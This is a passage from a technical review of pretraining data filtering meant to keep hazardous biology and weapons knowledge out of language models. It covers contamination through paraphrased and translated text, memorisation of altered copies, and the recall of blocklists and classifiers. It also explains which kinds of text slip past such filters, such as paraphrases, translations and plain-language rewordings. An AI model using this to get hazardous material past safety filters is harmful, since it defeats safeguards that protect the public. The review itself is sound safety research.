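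How often restatements occur depends heavily on the subject. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one, and the researchers found none for MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, in the text they searched. A basic laboratory technique may, like the Python tasks, have many independent descriptions, while a specialised step known to a few research groups may have hardly any.

The same search also found that one of Olmo 3's later training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a test made of logic puzzles. A plain string search could have found these copies, so the fault was probably in how the team applied its checks rather than in the matching method. The team has since corrected the error.

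### What models learn from rewritten questions

Training on a paraphrase that a filter missed can raise a model's test score nearly as much as training on a copy. Yang and colleagues trained models on the rewritten questions and then tested them on the originals. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model went from 54.8 to 85.9 per cent on MMLU and from 28.7 to 95.3 per cent on GSM-8K. CodeLlama, a related programming model of the same size, went from 36.0 to 81.1 per cent on HumanEval. However, the MMLU models were trained on the rewritten test 16 times and on nothing else, which is very different from training on hundreds of billions of tokens that include a stray document.

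Spiesberger and colleagues used a setup closer to ordinary training. They wrote four variants of each question in half of MuSR and mixed the resulting 500 into a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through this set, three models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data. The models had learned something about how to solve this type of problem, not only the answers to particular questions.

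This extends the older finding by showing that a restatement can improve answers to questions it does not restate. But the rate of four variants per 10,000 examples came from MBPP, where duplicates are plentiful, not from MuSR, where the researchers had found none. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse during training. The benefit also varied by test. In separate experiments, rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one way of rewriting them lowered scores by more than eight points.

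Training on the text closest to the test questions, excluding duplicates, did not clearly improve scores on any of the three tests, and it made ZebraLogic scores much worse. Gains from training on MuSR variants did not carry over to a second reasoning test, but the model scored near chance on that test throughout, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect. Training on rewritten MBPP tasks, however, raised HumanEval scores from 55 to 67 per cent. The MuSR and ZebraLogic results do not show that related text left behind by a filter is harmless, because both tests measure reasoning, and a model may learn facts from related text more easily than it learns a method.

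### Translated text

The table of detector scores shows that a multilingual embedding model can recognise a translation. However, few pipelines check for translations, and a language model trained on one can use what it learned to answer questions in another language.

Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, tested this with two models that understand several languages. They translated three English tests into seven languages and trained a separate copy of each model on each translated test, going through it 36 times. They then gave all the models the original English questions. These are the scores on MMLU:

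| Language of the training questions | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 63.8% | 60.1% |
| English | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| Spanish | 80.6% | 77.5% |
| Italian | 79.9% | 75.0% |
| French | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| Chinese | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Korean | 68.1% | 62.0% |
| Japanese | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| German | 65.3% | 73.2% |

Every language raised both models' English scores, though never by as much as training on the English questions did. European languages generally helped more than Asian ones, perhaps because they share more vocabulary with English, but German helped the Llama model only slightly. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, the Llama model rose from 42 per cent to between 82 and 95. Most of the answer choices are numbers, which translation leaves unchanged, so this result is weaker evidence that what a model learns in one language carries over to another.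 On ARC-Challenge, another multiple-choice test, several languages lowered the scores. Yao and colleagues, who translated the questions with an 8-billion-parameter model, suspect that poor translations were the cause.

They also found that the gains came partly from memorising answers rather than knowing the subject. They made MMLU easier by replacing each wrong answer with the right answer to another question, so that most choices no longer fitted the question. The clean Llama model's score rose from 64 to 90 per cent, but the score of the model trained on Spanish questions fell from 81 to 63 per cent, apparently because it recognised all the choices as correct answers from its training.

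Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, report smaller gains from a milder experiment. They fine-tuned four models on English training data mixed with Arabic translations of 0, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of a test. All four models scored higher on the English MMLU with each increase in Arabic material. Mistral, the largest model, gained the most, rising from 57.7 to 69.0 per cent. Qwen gained three points, and Gemma rose from below the 25 per cent expected from guessing to just above it. Results were mixed on a second test, in which the model finds an answer in a passage supplied with the question. Mistral's score on that test fell sharply when the researchers added all the Arabic material.

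A developer could look for translated material by examining the trained model, but the checks that both teams tried mostly failed. Most of them test whether the model remembers particular wording. In one, the model is asked to recite the answer choices for a question. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the overlap with the real MMLU choices was 73 per cent for the Llama model trained on English questions, but only 2 to 5 per cent for those trained on translations, compared with 10 per cent for the clean model.

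Neither team measured how often translated copies occur naturally in a corpus, and deduplication statistics won't show it if a pipeline never compares text across languages. Öhman and colleagues split the Nordic Pile by language before fuzzy deduplication, mainly because of hardware limits. Their machines had at most 256 gigabytes of memory, so they never processed more than 80 gigabytes of text at a time. They also divided the English text into parts and deduplicated each part separately, so any near-copies in different parts went undetected. A developer who trains only on English, as the Olmo 3 team did, removes most translations with the language filter. A developer training a multilingual model would have to search for them.

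### Altered copies and memorisation

Matching also misses copies with small, scattered changes, but these copies still strongly affect memorisation. To measure this effect, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, generated 200 artificial passages of 100 tokens and chose about half at random. They inserted each chosen passage into a book ten times, once in its original form and nine times with changes. The researchers then trained existing models further on 100 such books and tested how well the probabilities a model assigned to the passages separated the planted ones from the rest. They repeated the experiment with one to ten exact copies to work out how many exact copies had the same effect as an altered one.

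In the four main models, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced added 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced still added 13% to 19% as much. Inserting a random token after every 20 tokens reduced a copy's effect only to 83%. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced would therefore add more to memorisation than one exact copy, and according to the match formula, a MinHash program would probably keep both.

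Full paraphrases were worth much less, between 0.13 and 0.34, and those that kept more of the original word sequences were worth more. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random was worth more than any of the paraphrases, even though such replacements often make the text nonsensical. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this type of memory depends mainly on wording, not meaning, but caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently.

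This does not contradict the large gains that Yang and colleagues got from paraphrased questions, because the two teams measured different things. A model can learn from a paraphrase that ducks lay 16 eggs a day without becoming any more likely to reproduce the original sentence. For hazardous text, the content matters more than the wording, so the low values for paraphrases should not reassure a developer.

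Altered copies are also common in corpora that developers have already deduplicated. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose makers had removed documents with a similarity above 0.8. They picked 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times word for word. They searched 5 per cent of the corpus and scaled up the results to estimate that each passage had another 3,000 copies within ten edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Deleting every copy that shared a run of 50 tokens with the original would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits. Some of these passages come from templates, such as the nearly identical Wikipedia articles on French communes.

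The researchers chose heavily repeated passages, so most text will have far fewer variants. Their earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), covers a broader range of repeated passages in The Pile, another open corpus. Almost 30 per cent of those passages had at least one variant with at most four tokens replaced.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained on a web corpus before and after deduplication. It counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced its last 50 tokens exactly when given the text before them. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original corpus, removing repeated strings cut the memorised share from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent. Deduplication stopped helping for passages with more than about 100 occurrences, perhaps because it left some variants behind.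 Carlini and colleagues suspect that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies, which is more likely when a text has hundreds of them. If so, notorious documents that people have reposted and edited for years are the hardest to remove completely by matching, even though they are the easiest to list for removal.

### Retraining after removing the text

In the experiment closest to safety filtering, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*). They gave the model half of the first 50 tokens of every document and recorded each time it produced the other half exactly. A model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for 151,598 passages. The researchers then deleted those passages from the corpus, trained a new model from scratch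 on the rest, and repeated the test.

When Liu and colleagues deleted only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the passages. When they deleted every 50-token stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. They searched the original corpus for a random sample of the passages that the new models could still complete, and in every case found near-copies that had escaped the filter. After the strictest filtering, the passages that the models could still complete were increasingly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case of a model reconstructing a passage creatively, though their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters.

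Strict matching can therefore stop small models from reciting almost all of a known set of passages. But a five-token rule also deletes harmless text, since many ordinary phrases are that long. It would also miss a thorough paraphrase, and the test would not measure what the model learned from it.

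## How accurately classifiers find hazardous documents

Unlike matching, a classifier can flag hazardous text that nobody has listed, but how well it does this depends on its training examples. Published classifier scores are high, but they mostly come from test documents that closely resemble the ones used to build the filter.

### Building a blocklist and a classifier from papers

O'Brien and colleagues started with the 24,453 papers on proxy topics that accompany WMDP-Bio and another 66,360 on general biology. They set some aside for testing and prompted Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to list scientific terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers that rarely occur in ordinary writing. They then used the same model to classify whether each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. Finally, they kept only the terms for which at least 40 per cent of occurrences were in proxy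 papers, which left 6,178.

The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. Many of the terms are harmless, and a random sample includes "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells". Llama was instructed to leave out words that the Covid-19 pandemic had made common, such as "coronavirus", but "coronaviruses" is still on the list.

For the second stage, the team trained ModernBERT-Large, a small text-classification model, on 198,184 labelled documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, whereas a web corpus might present the same knowledge in a lecture transcript, a news article or an exam. The researchers therefore had a Llama model rewrite every proxy paper in all three forms, along with a sample of the general biology papers. They kept all versions of a paper in the same data split, so the classifier was never tested on a rewrite of a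 paper it had been trained on. The rewriting took about half the computation used for their most compute-intensive filter, but the whole filter still needed less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the language model.

They also added about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged. Llama 3.3 sorted these into proxy and non-proxy, with instructions to count borderline cases as proxy knowledge.

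ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens at a time. The program splits longer documents into pieces and flags the whole document if any piece scores above the threshold, so a short hazardous passage can get a long page about something else flagged. The team set the threshold at 0.0105, so the classifier rejects a document even if its estimated probability of containing proxy knowledge is only slightly above 1 per cent.

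Both main filters, however, used only the blocklist on the main corpus, removing 8.42 per cent of the documents. One also used the classifier in the shorter final stage of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent.

### What the blocklist's scores measure

The researchers tested the blocklist on documents they had held back:

| Type of test document | With proxy knowledge | Without |
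|---|---|---|
| Papers and other texts with expert labels | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Papers rewritten as articles, lectures or exams | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama | 1,027 | 6,637 |

Without the web documents, the blocklist had 98 per cent recall and 58 per cent precision. Adding them lowered precision to 44 per cent and left recall unchanged. The terms came only from the training papers, so this is a fair test of whether the list can recognise unfamiliar papers in the same field, which it does very well.

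The web results are much less informative because the test included only web documents that the blocklist had already flagged. It therefore had to raise false alarms on all 6,637 harmless ones and could not miss any of the 1,027 hazardous ones. The published percentages imply that the blocklist missed about 194 documents whether or not the web pages are counted. The drop in precision follows from how the team selected the pages, and the blocklist's recall on web text remains unknown.

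Llama's labels allow a better estimate of precision on the web. Llama judged that 8,538 of the roughly 75,000 flagged documents, or about 11 per cent, contained proxy knowledge. If that sample is typical, nearly nine in ten of the documents that the blocklist removed from the main corpus were harmless, and flagged documents with proxy knowledge made up about 1 per cent of the whole corpus. In a more lenient version of the filter, with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed a similar share of the main corpus, 0.94 per cent, but it had been trained partly on the same labels.

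The rewritten papers are an easier test than they seem, because a blocklist of technical terms will catch texts that keep those terms. The model had instructions to keep all technical terminology in articles and lectures, but not in exams. O'Brien and colleagues don't break down the 194 misses by form, but even if all of them were exams, the blocklist would still have caught about 92 per cent of the exams. These results don't show how well it would catch a laboratory method explained in everyday words, as a hobbyist might explain it on a forum.

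The paper gives the ModernBERT classifier's threshold and the share of documents removed, but no precision or recall. The version that O'Brien and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026 doesn't add them. The team looked at random samples of what the two stages together had removed, which included a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic, and a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably have a high false positive rate. They did not measure the filters' accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They infer that recall was sufficient from the finished models' low WMDP-Bio scores.

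That inference is reasonable for the knowledge that WMDP-Bio covers. But it cannot reveal missed documents on subjects that the test leaves out.

### Six methods and a synthetic test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, targeted a broader range of text, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared half a dozen ways of finding it, some of them variants of the same idea, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*.

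| Method | How it scores a document | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Density of listed names that call for caution | Lowest |
| FastText | Single words and pairs of neighbouring words, with weights learned from labelled examples | Very low |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag | High |
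| Holdout loss | How much more predictable the text is to a model exposed to harmful documents than to an ordinary one | High |

The last method uses a "canary" model, which the team made by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents or putting such documents in its prompt. If the canary predicts a new document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful ones. Someone has to collect the harmful examples, but the method doesn't require a written definition of what counts as harmful.

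Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce harmless documents, and a version of it that does not refuse requests answered WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. On this set, the prompted classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned classifier 0.94. Chen and colleagues did not score name matching, which covers only some kinds of harm.

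These are high scores on a fairly easy task. Each document answers one exam question, and its label depends on which exam the question came from. The test has no documents that cover several subjects, mention a dangerous one in passing, or bury a useful detail in a discussion of something else, as web pages can.

Chen and colleagues found that classifiers' ranking on synthetic documents did not predict which filter would work on real data. A prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on the synthetic documents but was too expensive to run over a whole corpus, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier and tried adding the prompted one as a second step. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to lower that score. The researchers suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic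 ones. They also suspect that labelled examples convey a subtle definition of harm better than written instructions do.

The researchers also read samples of the text that their classifier had flagged in the corpus and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This checked the classifier's precision but not its recall, which would have required looking for harmful text among the documents it let through.

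An F1 score also depends on how common hazardous documents are in the test. Suppose a classifier catches 94 per cent of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 6 per cent of harmless ones. If half the test documents are hazardous, its F1 score is 0.94. If one in 10,000 is hazardous, the same classifier has a precision of about 0.16 per cent and an F1 score of about 0.003. A developer can raise the threshold to remove less harmless text, but recall then falls by an amount that a score from a balanced test does not show.

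### Labelling tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents can discard useful text because of a few hazardous sentences, and it can miss short passages that are enough to teach a model something. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English training documents, apparently because they contained short French quotations. They therefore trained a classifier to flag individual tokens, so that a developer can hide those tokens from the language model, or stop it from learning to predict them, and keep the rest of the document.

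The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring. They tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Medicine was convenient because labelled medical text is plentiful, but it is also much more common in ordinary writing than weapons research, so their scores may not carry over to a rare subject.

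Labelling documents is straightforward: they asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether each one was medical. Labelling tokens is harder because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security, and because whole phrases matter. In "insert the catheter", they wanted all three words labelled. They obtained the labels in four steps:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. This one worked on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google.
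2. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged which descriptions were medical. After discarding unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 medical features.
3. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly, at four or more standard deviations above their average.
4. They extended the label to any neighbouring token to which at least one medical feature responded at all, and repeated this until no more labels changed.

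Requiring two features in the third step reduces errors from broad features, which may respond to biochemistry as well as medicine. The fourth step turns isolated keywords into phrases. Rathi and Radford chose the settings mostly by looking at the results, and say the labels still contain systematic errors.

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a smaller classifier. It combines two 224-million-parameter language models, one that reads forwards and one that reads backwards, so it can use the context on both sides of a word. The training set had 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from a collection that was about three-quarters academic papers and one-quarter web pages. The test set consisted only of web pages from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational English text that the researchers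 planned to filter.

The token classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on this test, compared with 0.812 for a simple classifier built on ModernBERT-Large, the model that O'Brien and colleagues used. The lower score does not show how accurate O'Brien and colleagues' classifier was, because they retrained the whole model to judge documents. Rathi and Radford left the model unchanged and trained only a thin layer on top to judge tokens.

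For whole documents, a classifier built on the same pair of models scored 0.941. This does not show that document filtering is more accurate than token filtering, because the document score measures agreement with Claude's judgement of a page, while the token score measures agreement with the noisy autoencoder labels. A token classifier would lose points wherever it was right and the label was wrong.

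The token classifier also worked better with poor labels. To simulate a subject with few good labels, Rathi and Radford trained a small, weak classifier and used its output to train a larger one. The larger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at labelling tokens, but consistently less accurate at labelling documents. A developer with only rough labels for a hazardous subject may therefore have reason to label tokens rather than documents, although this result comes only from medicine.

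### How many hazardous documents remain

Suppose, for illustration, that one document in 10,000 is hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues' corpus of 410 million documents would then contain 41,000 hazardous ones. A filter with 98 per cent recall would miss about 820 of them, or roughly a million tokens out of 500 billion if they were of average length. To catch the other 40,000 or so, the blocklist would delete 34.5 million documents, or 8.42 per cent of the corpus. It would remove more than 850 harmless documents for every hazardous one.

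The result depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured on the real corpus, the share of hazardous documents and the recall:

| Recall | Documents missed if 1 in 10,000 is hazardous | Documents missed if 1 in 100 is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 820 | 82,000 |
| 90% | 4,100 | 410,000 |
| 70% | 12,300 | 1,230,000 |

The right-hand column is plausible if the filter targets proxy knowledge, since, judging by Llama's labels, about 1 per cent of the corpus contains it. Dangerous text should be much rarer.

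Adding a classifier after the blocklist saves harmless documents but can only lower recall, because the classifier checks only the documents that the blocklist flags. If it caught 95 per cent of the hazardous documents sent to it, overall recall would fall from 98 to about 93 per cent. In the one-in-10,000 example, the number of hazardous documents missed would rise from 820 to about 2,800. This loss of recall may explain why O'Brien and colleagues chose such a low threshold.

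A blocklist misses texts that use few of its terms, such as short notes, plain-language explanations and pages with unusual spellings, so the missed documents would not be a random sample. If one set of lecture notes gets through because its author avoids jargon, the author's other notes probably will too. A developer who assumes that the filter removes the same share of every kind of document may therefore leave one kind almost untouched.

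A developer could estimate recall by labelling a random sample of the documents that the filter kept. If one document in 10,000 were hazardous and recall were 98 per cent, only about one kept document in 460,000 would be a hazardous one that the filter missed, so finding even ten would mean checking several million. Recall is much easier to estimate for proxy knowledge, which is more common. If 1 per cent of the corpus contained it, a sample of 75,000 kept documents should include about 16 misses at 98 per cent recall and about 250 at 70 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama label that many flagged documents, so labelling as many unflagged ones would have been feasible. People would still need to check the documents that Llama labelled as containing proxy knowledge, because an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 75 false positives.

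O'Brien and colleagues concluded that removing too little is a more common concern than removing too much, because deleting a lot of harmless text did little damage to the models' general abilities. If so, developers need to know a classifier's recall more than any other measure of its accuracy, but they have the least evidence about recall on real web text.

### Unfamiliar subjects and other languages

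All three teams used language models to produce at least some of their labels or test documents. This makes large tests possible, but a classifier trained on a model's labels will tend to repeat the model's mistakes, and a test labelled by the same model will count those mistakes as correct. Rathi and Radford also point out that their labelling models were far more capable than the models they trained. A company building a model more capable than any existing one will not have a more capable model to label its data, and may have to rely on experts for the hardest cases.

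Rathi and Radford note that some text may improve a hazardous ability without containing any obvious knowledge of it, and that a classifier trained to recognise the hazardous subject could let such text through. More training examples of the same kind would not solve this, even with perfect labels, because the labels identify only text about the subject.

A more practical gap is that none of the three teams reports how well its filter finds hazardous text in languages other than English. O'Brien and colleagues built and tested their filter on English text, as did Rathi and Radford, and Chen and colleagues do not mention languages. Developers of multilingual models therefore cannot use any of these scores as a guide.

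A blocklist of English terms would probably still catch some foreign scientific papers, because Latin species names and the codes for genes and cell lines often stay the same in other languages. It should do worse on popular writing, and worse still on text that puts these names in another script. The classifier's behaviour is harder to predict. O'Brien and colleagues' filter, for example, wrongly removed a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. The researchers suspect that the French text caused the error, because the classifier was trained only on English. The classifier may also miss hazardous French text, but they did not test this.

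Restricting a corpus to English reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-2 learned some French even though its corpus had been filtered to English. Missed translations could matter a great deal in a multilingual corpus, since Yao and colleagues found that models trained on translated test questions could use what they had learned to answer the English originals. A developer could translate the labelled papers, much as O'Brien and colleagues rewrote them as lectures and exams, and hold back some of the translations to measure recall in each language. The rewriting used only about 0.4 per cent as much computation as training their language model, so computation is unlikely to be the main obstacle for widely spoken languages. For languages that the translating model handles poorly, both the training examples and the test would be unreliable.

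## What models trained on filtered data still know

A classifier's recall measures how much hazardous text gets past a filter, but not how much a model learns from that text. A developer can measure the learning by training two models that differ only in how their data was filtered, then giving both the same tests. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford all did this. In each experiment, the filtered model performed worse on the target subject and almost as well on everything else. It is harder to say how much worse, partly because the three teams measured it in different ways.

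### Four filters for biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on unfiltered data and four on filtered data. They filtered the main corpus and the data for the shorter final stage of training with either the blocklist alone or the blocklist followed by the classifier, and the four models cover every combination. All five models processed 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their text to replace what had been removed.

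| Filter on main corpus | Filter in final stage | Robust multiple choice | Completion | General tests (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

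The multiple-choice column gives scores on the robust set of 868 WMDP-Bio questions, and the completion column gives scores on the version of the test that never shows the model the choices together. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on both.

All four filtered models score close to chance on the completion test but still 9 to 12 points above chance on the multiple-choice test. The model with the strictest filter, which used the blocklist in both stages, kept 58 per cent of the unfiltered model's lead over chance.

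Part of that remaining lead may be test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues found signs of this when they tried to teach filtered models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers with deliberate errors and added the results to the final stage of training. The false papers often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that familiarity with biological vocabulary helped the models spot likely answers.

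But the completion test may also be too hard to detect partial knowledge. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, scored nine points higher than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, yet both scored 36 per cent on completion. A score near chance on completion is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks knowledge. The filtered models probably retain some, at least enough ordinary biology to rule out an implausible answer.

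The unfiltered model correctly answered 73 per cent of the 405 questions that the team dropped, and the model with the strictest filter answered 49 per cent. Removing biology papers should have made little difference if models answered these questions by tricks alone, so the questions seem to test knowledge as well. Dropping them made tricks less useful on the test but also removed some of the effect that the team wanted to measure.

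Filtering might also have lowered scores by deleting pages that look like exams, leaving the model less familiar with the format. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points. The filtered models also still scored lower when the prompt included 16 sample questions with their answers.

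### Why the blocklist was enough

The differences between the four filters are too small to rank them. With 868 questions, chance alone shifts a score by about 1.6 points, and the team trained only one model for each combination.

The design of the filters also explains much of the similarity. The classifier only reviews documents that the blocklist has flagged, so all four combinations miss the same documents at the first step. Because the threshold was low, the classifier returned few documents with proxy knowledge to the training data. Most of the documents it returned were probably harmless, and deleting them as well has little effect on a WMDP-Bio score because they contain little that the test covers.

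Poor precision should instead reduce general knowledge, and the reduction was small. The MMLU score fell from 44.9 to 43.2 per cent with the blocklist in both stages, and to 44.8 per cent when the classifier reviewed the final stage. The higher general averages in the table come mostly from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model scored 47 per cent on LAMBADA in this comparison but 52 per cent elsewhere in the same paper, so the higher averages do not show that filtering improves a model. Without LAMBADA, all five averages lie between 58.3 and 59.2 per cent.

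These results support using a crude filter when a developer can accept losing 8 per cent of the corpus. They are weaker evidence about how much a filter can miss, because all four combinations were strict. O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained on data filtered with the more lenient classifier threshold, but they left it out of their comparison of filters.

The unfiltered model had also learned little of the hazardous material. The team stopped training once the model passed 50 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio test, to save money for the filtering experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger but had far more training, scores 65 per cent on the robust questions, compared with 43 per cent for the unfiltered model. If a filter misses a small share of the relevant text, a model with that much training might learn more from what remains.

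### A third of a small margin

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic report that filtering lowered their model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 per cent to 30.8 per cent, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because they measure scores relative to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8.

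This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it magnifies errors when the lead is small. Each score has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If both scores are off by the full margin, the reduction could be as low as 25 per cent or as high as 41 per cent.

By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed 42 per cent of the model's lead over chance on the robust multiple-choice test and all of it on the completion test. The two teams' multiple-choice results are therefore closer than drops of 2.9 and 7.6 points suggest, although the subjects, questions and models all differed. Chen and colleagues describe their model only as medium-sized. Its score before filtering, 33.7 per cent, reflected so little knowledge of the subject that the experiment can show only that filtering reduces such knowledge, not by how much.

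The team drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. At the chosen threshold, the filtered model showed no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or natural science.

The small fine-tuned classifier worked best on its own. Adding a list of dangerous names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the classifier had already caught most of the pages containing them. Adding the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the filter worse, although it had scored highest on the synthetic test documents. Chen and colleagues attributed this to their test documents and written rules. Chance may also have contributed, since a change of one percentage point on the weapons questions moves the relative score by more than 11 points.

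Rathi and Radford found the opposite when they filtered a corpus with each of their own classifiers, removing exactly 20 per cent of tokens every time. The classifiers with better scores made better filters. The scores were probably a better guide because Rathi and Radford had tested the classifiers on real pages from the collection they meant to filter.

### Measuring ignorance in computation

A test near chance cannot distinguish a model that knows little from one that knows nothing. Rathi and Radford therefore used a measure with no floor. They removed medicine from educational web pages, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and measured each model's loss on medical papers. Loss is a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, so a model that has learned medicine has a lower loss on medical text. They then converted the loss into an amount of computation:

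1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their medical loss against the computation used to train them. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line.
2. Train a filtered model with computation C_f and measure its medical loss.
3. Find the point on the line with the same loss, and read off the computation C_b that an unfiltered model would have needed to reach it.
4. Divide C_f by C_b to get the effective compute slowdown.

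When the researchers removed whole documents from the training data, the largest models predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they instead replaced individual medical tokens with a blank marker, the largest models did only about as well as unfiltered models trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation.

These ratios can be converted to model sizes because Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so computation grew roughly with the square of model size. With a 30-fold slowdown, a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters is about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one with 330 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to about 22 million parameters, fewer than the smallest model in the series has. That figure therefore appears to depend on extending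 the line beyond the data, and "thousands" is a safer estimate than 7,000.

A large slowdown can also come from a moderate difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If each tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 10 per cent, for example, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss only 17 per cent higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss 50 per cent higher.

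The gap between the two methods comes largely from medical text in documents about other things. The document classifier labelled 18 per cent of documents as medical, but about 77 per cent contained at least one medical token. Most documents therefore had some medical content but were not removed, and the document-filtered model could learn from that content. Document filtering was also wasteful, because only half the tokens in the documents it removed were medical.

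Besides measuring loss, the researchers trained the largest models to answer questions, partly because one of their filtering methods directly stops a model from learning to predict medical tokens. On two sets of medical exam questions, models with either kind of filtering scored close to chance. The difference between the methods was clearer when the models wrote answers to common health questions and Claude Sonnet 4 graded them. Token filtering made correct answers 10 to 20 times rarer, and document filtering reduced them by less. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described symptoms. The filtered models used "cold" in its everyday sense of low temperature, not as an illness, and gave temperatures below which a person has a cold.

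### Errors in the labels

Rathi and Radford tested how much classifier errors matter by adding more of them. They took the labels from their best token classifier, which already disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and flipped a random share of them between medical and non-medical. Flipping 5 per cent of labels, for example, raises the error rate to about 15 per cent. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered text. The first added errors greatly reduced the slowdown, and further errors had less and less effect.

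Random flips are a simplification because a real classifier tends to miss the same kind of text repeatedly, such as plain-language explanations. A model might learn more from medical words in complete explanations than from the same number scattered at random.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, obtained a similar result with whole documents. They trained 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They had produced the Spanish stories by machine translation, so they knew exactly which ones to delete and could leave in a chosen share. The models' ability to predict Spanish improved quickly once a few Spanish stories were left in. Even 1 per cent of the Spanish text was about seven million tokens, enough to learn the basics of a language. A filter with 99 per cent recall can therefore leave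 a model with a usable skill if the subject is common in the corpus, though hazardous biology is much rarer than Spanish was in these stories.

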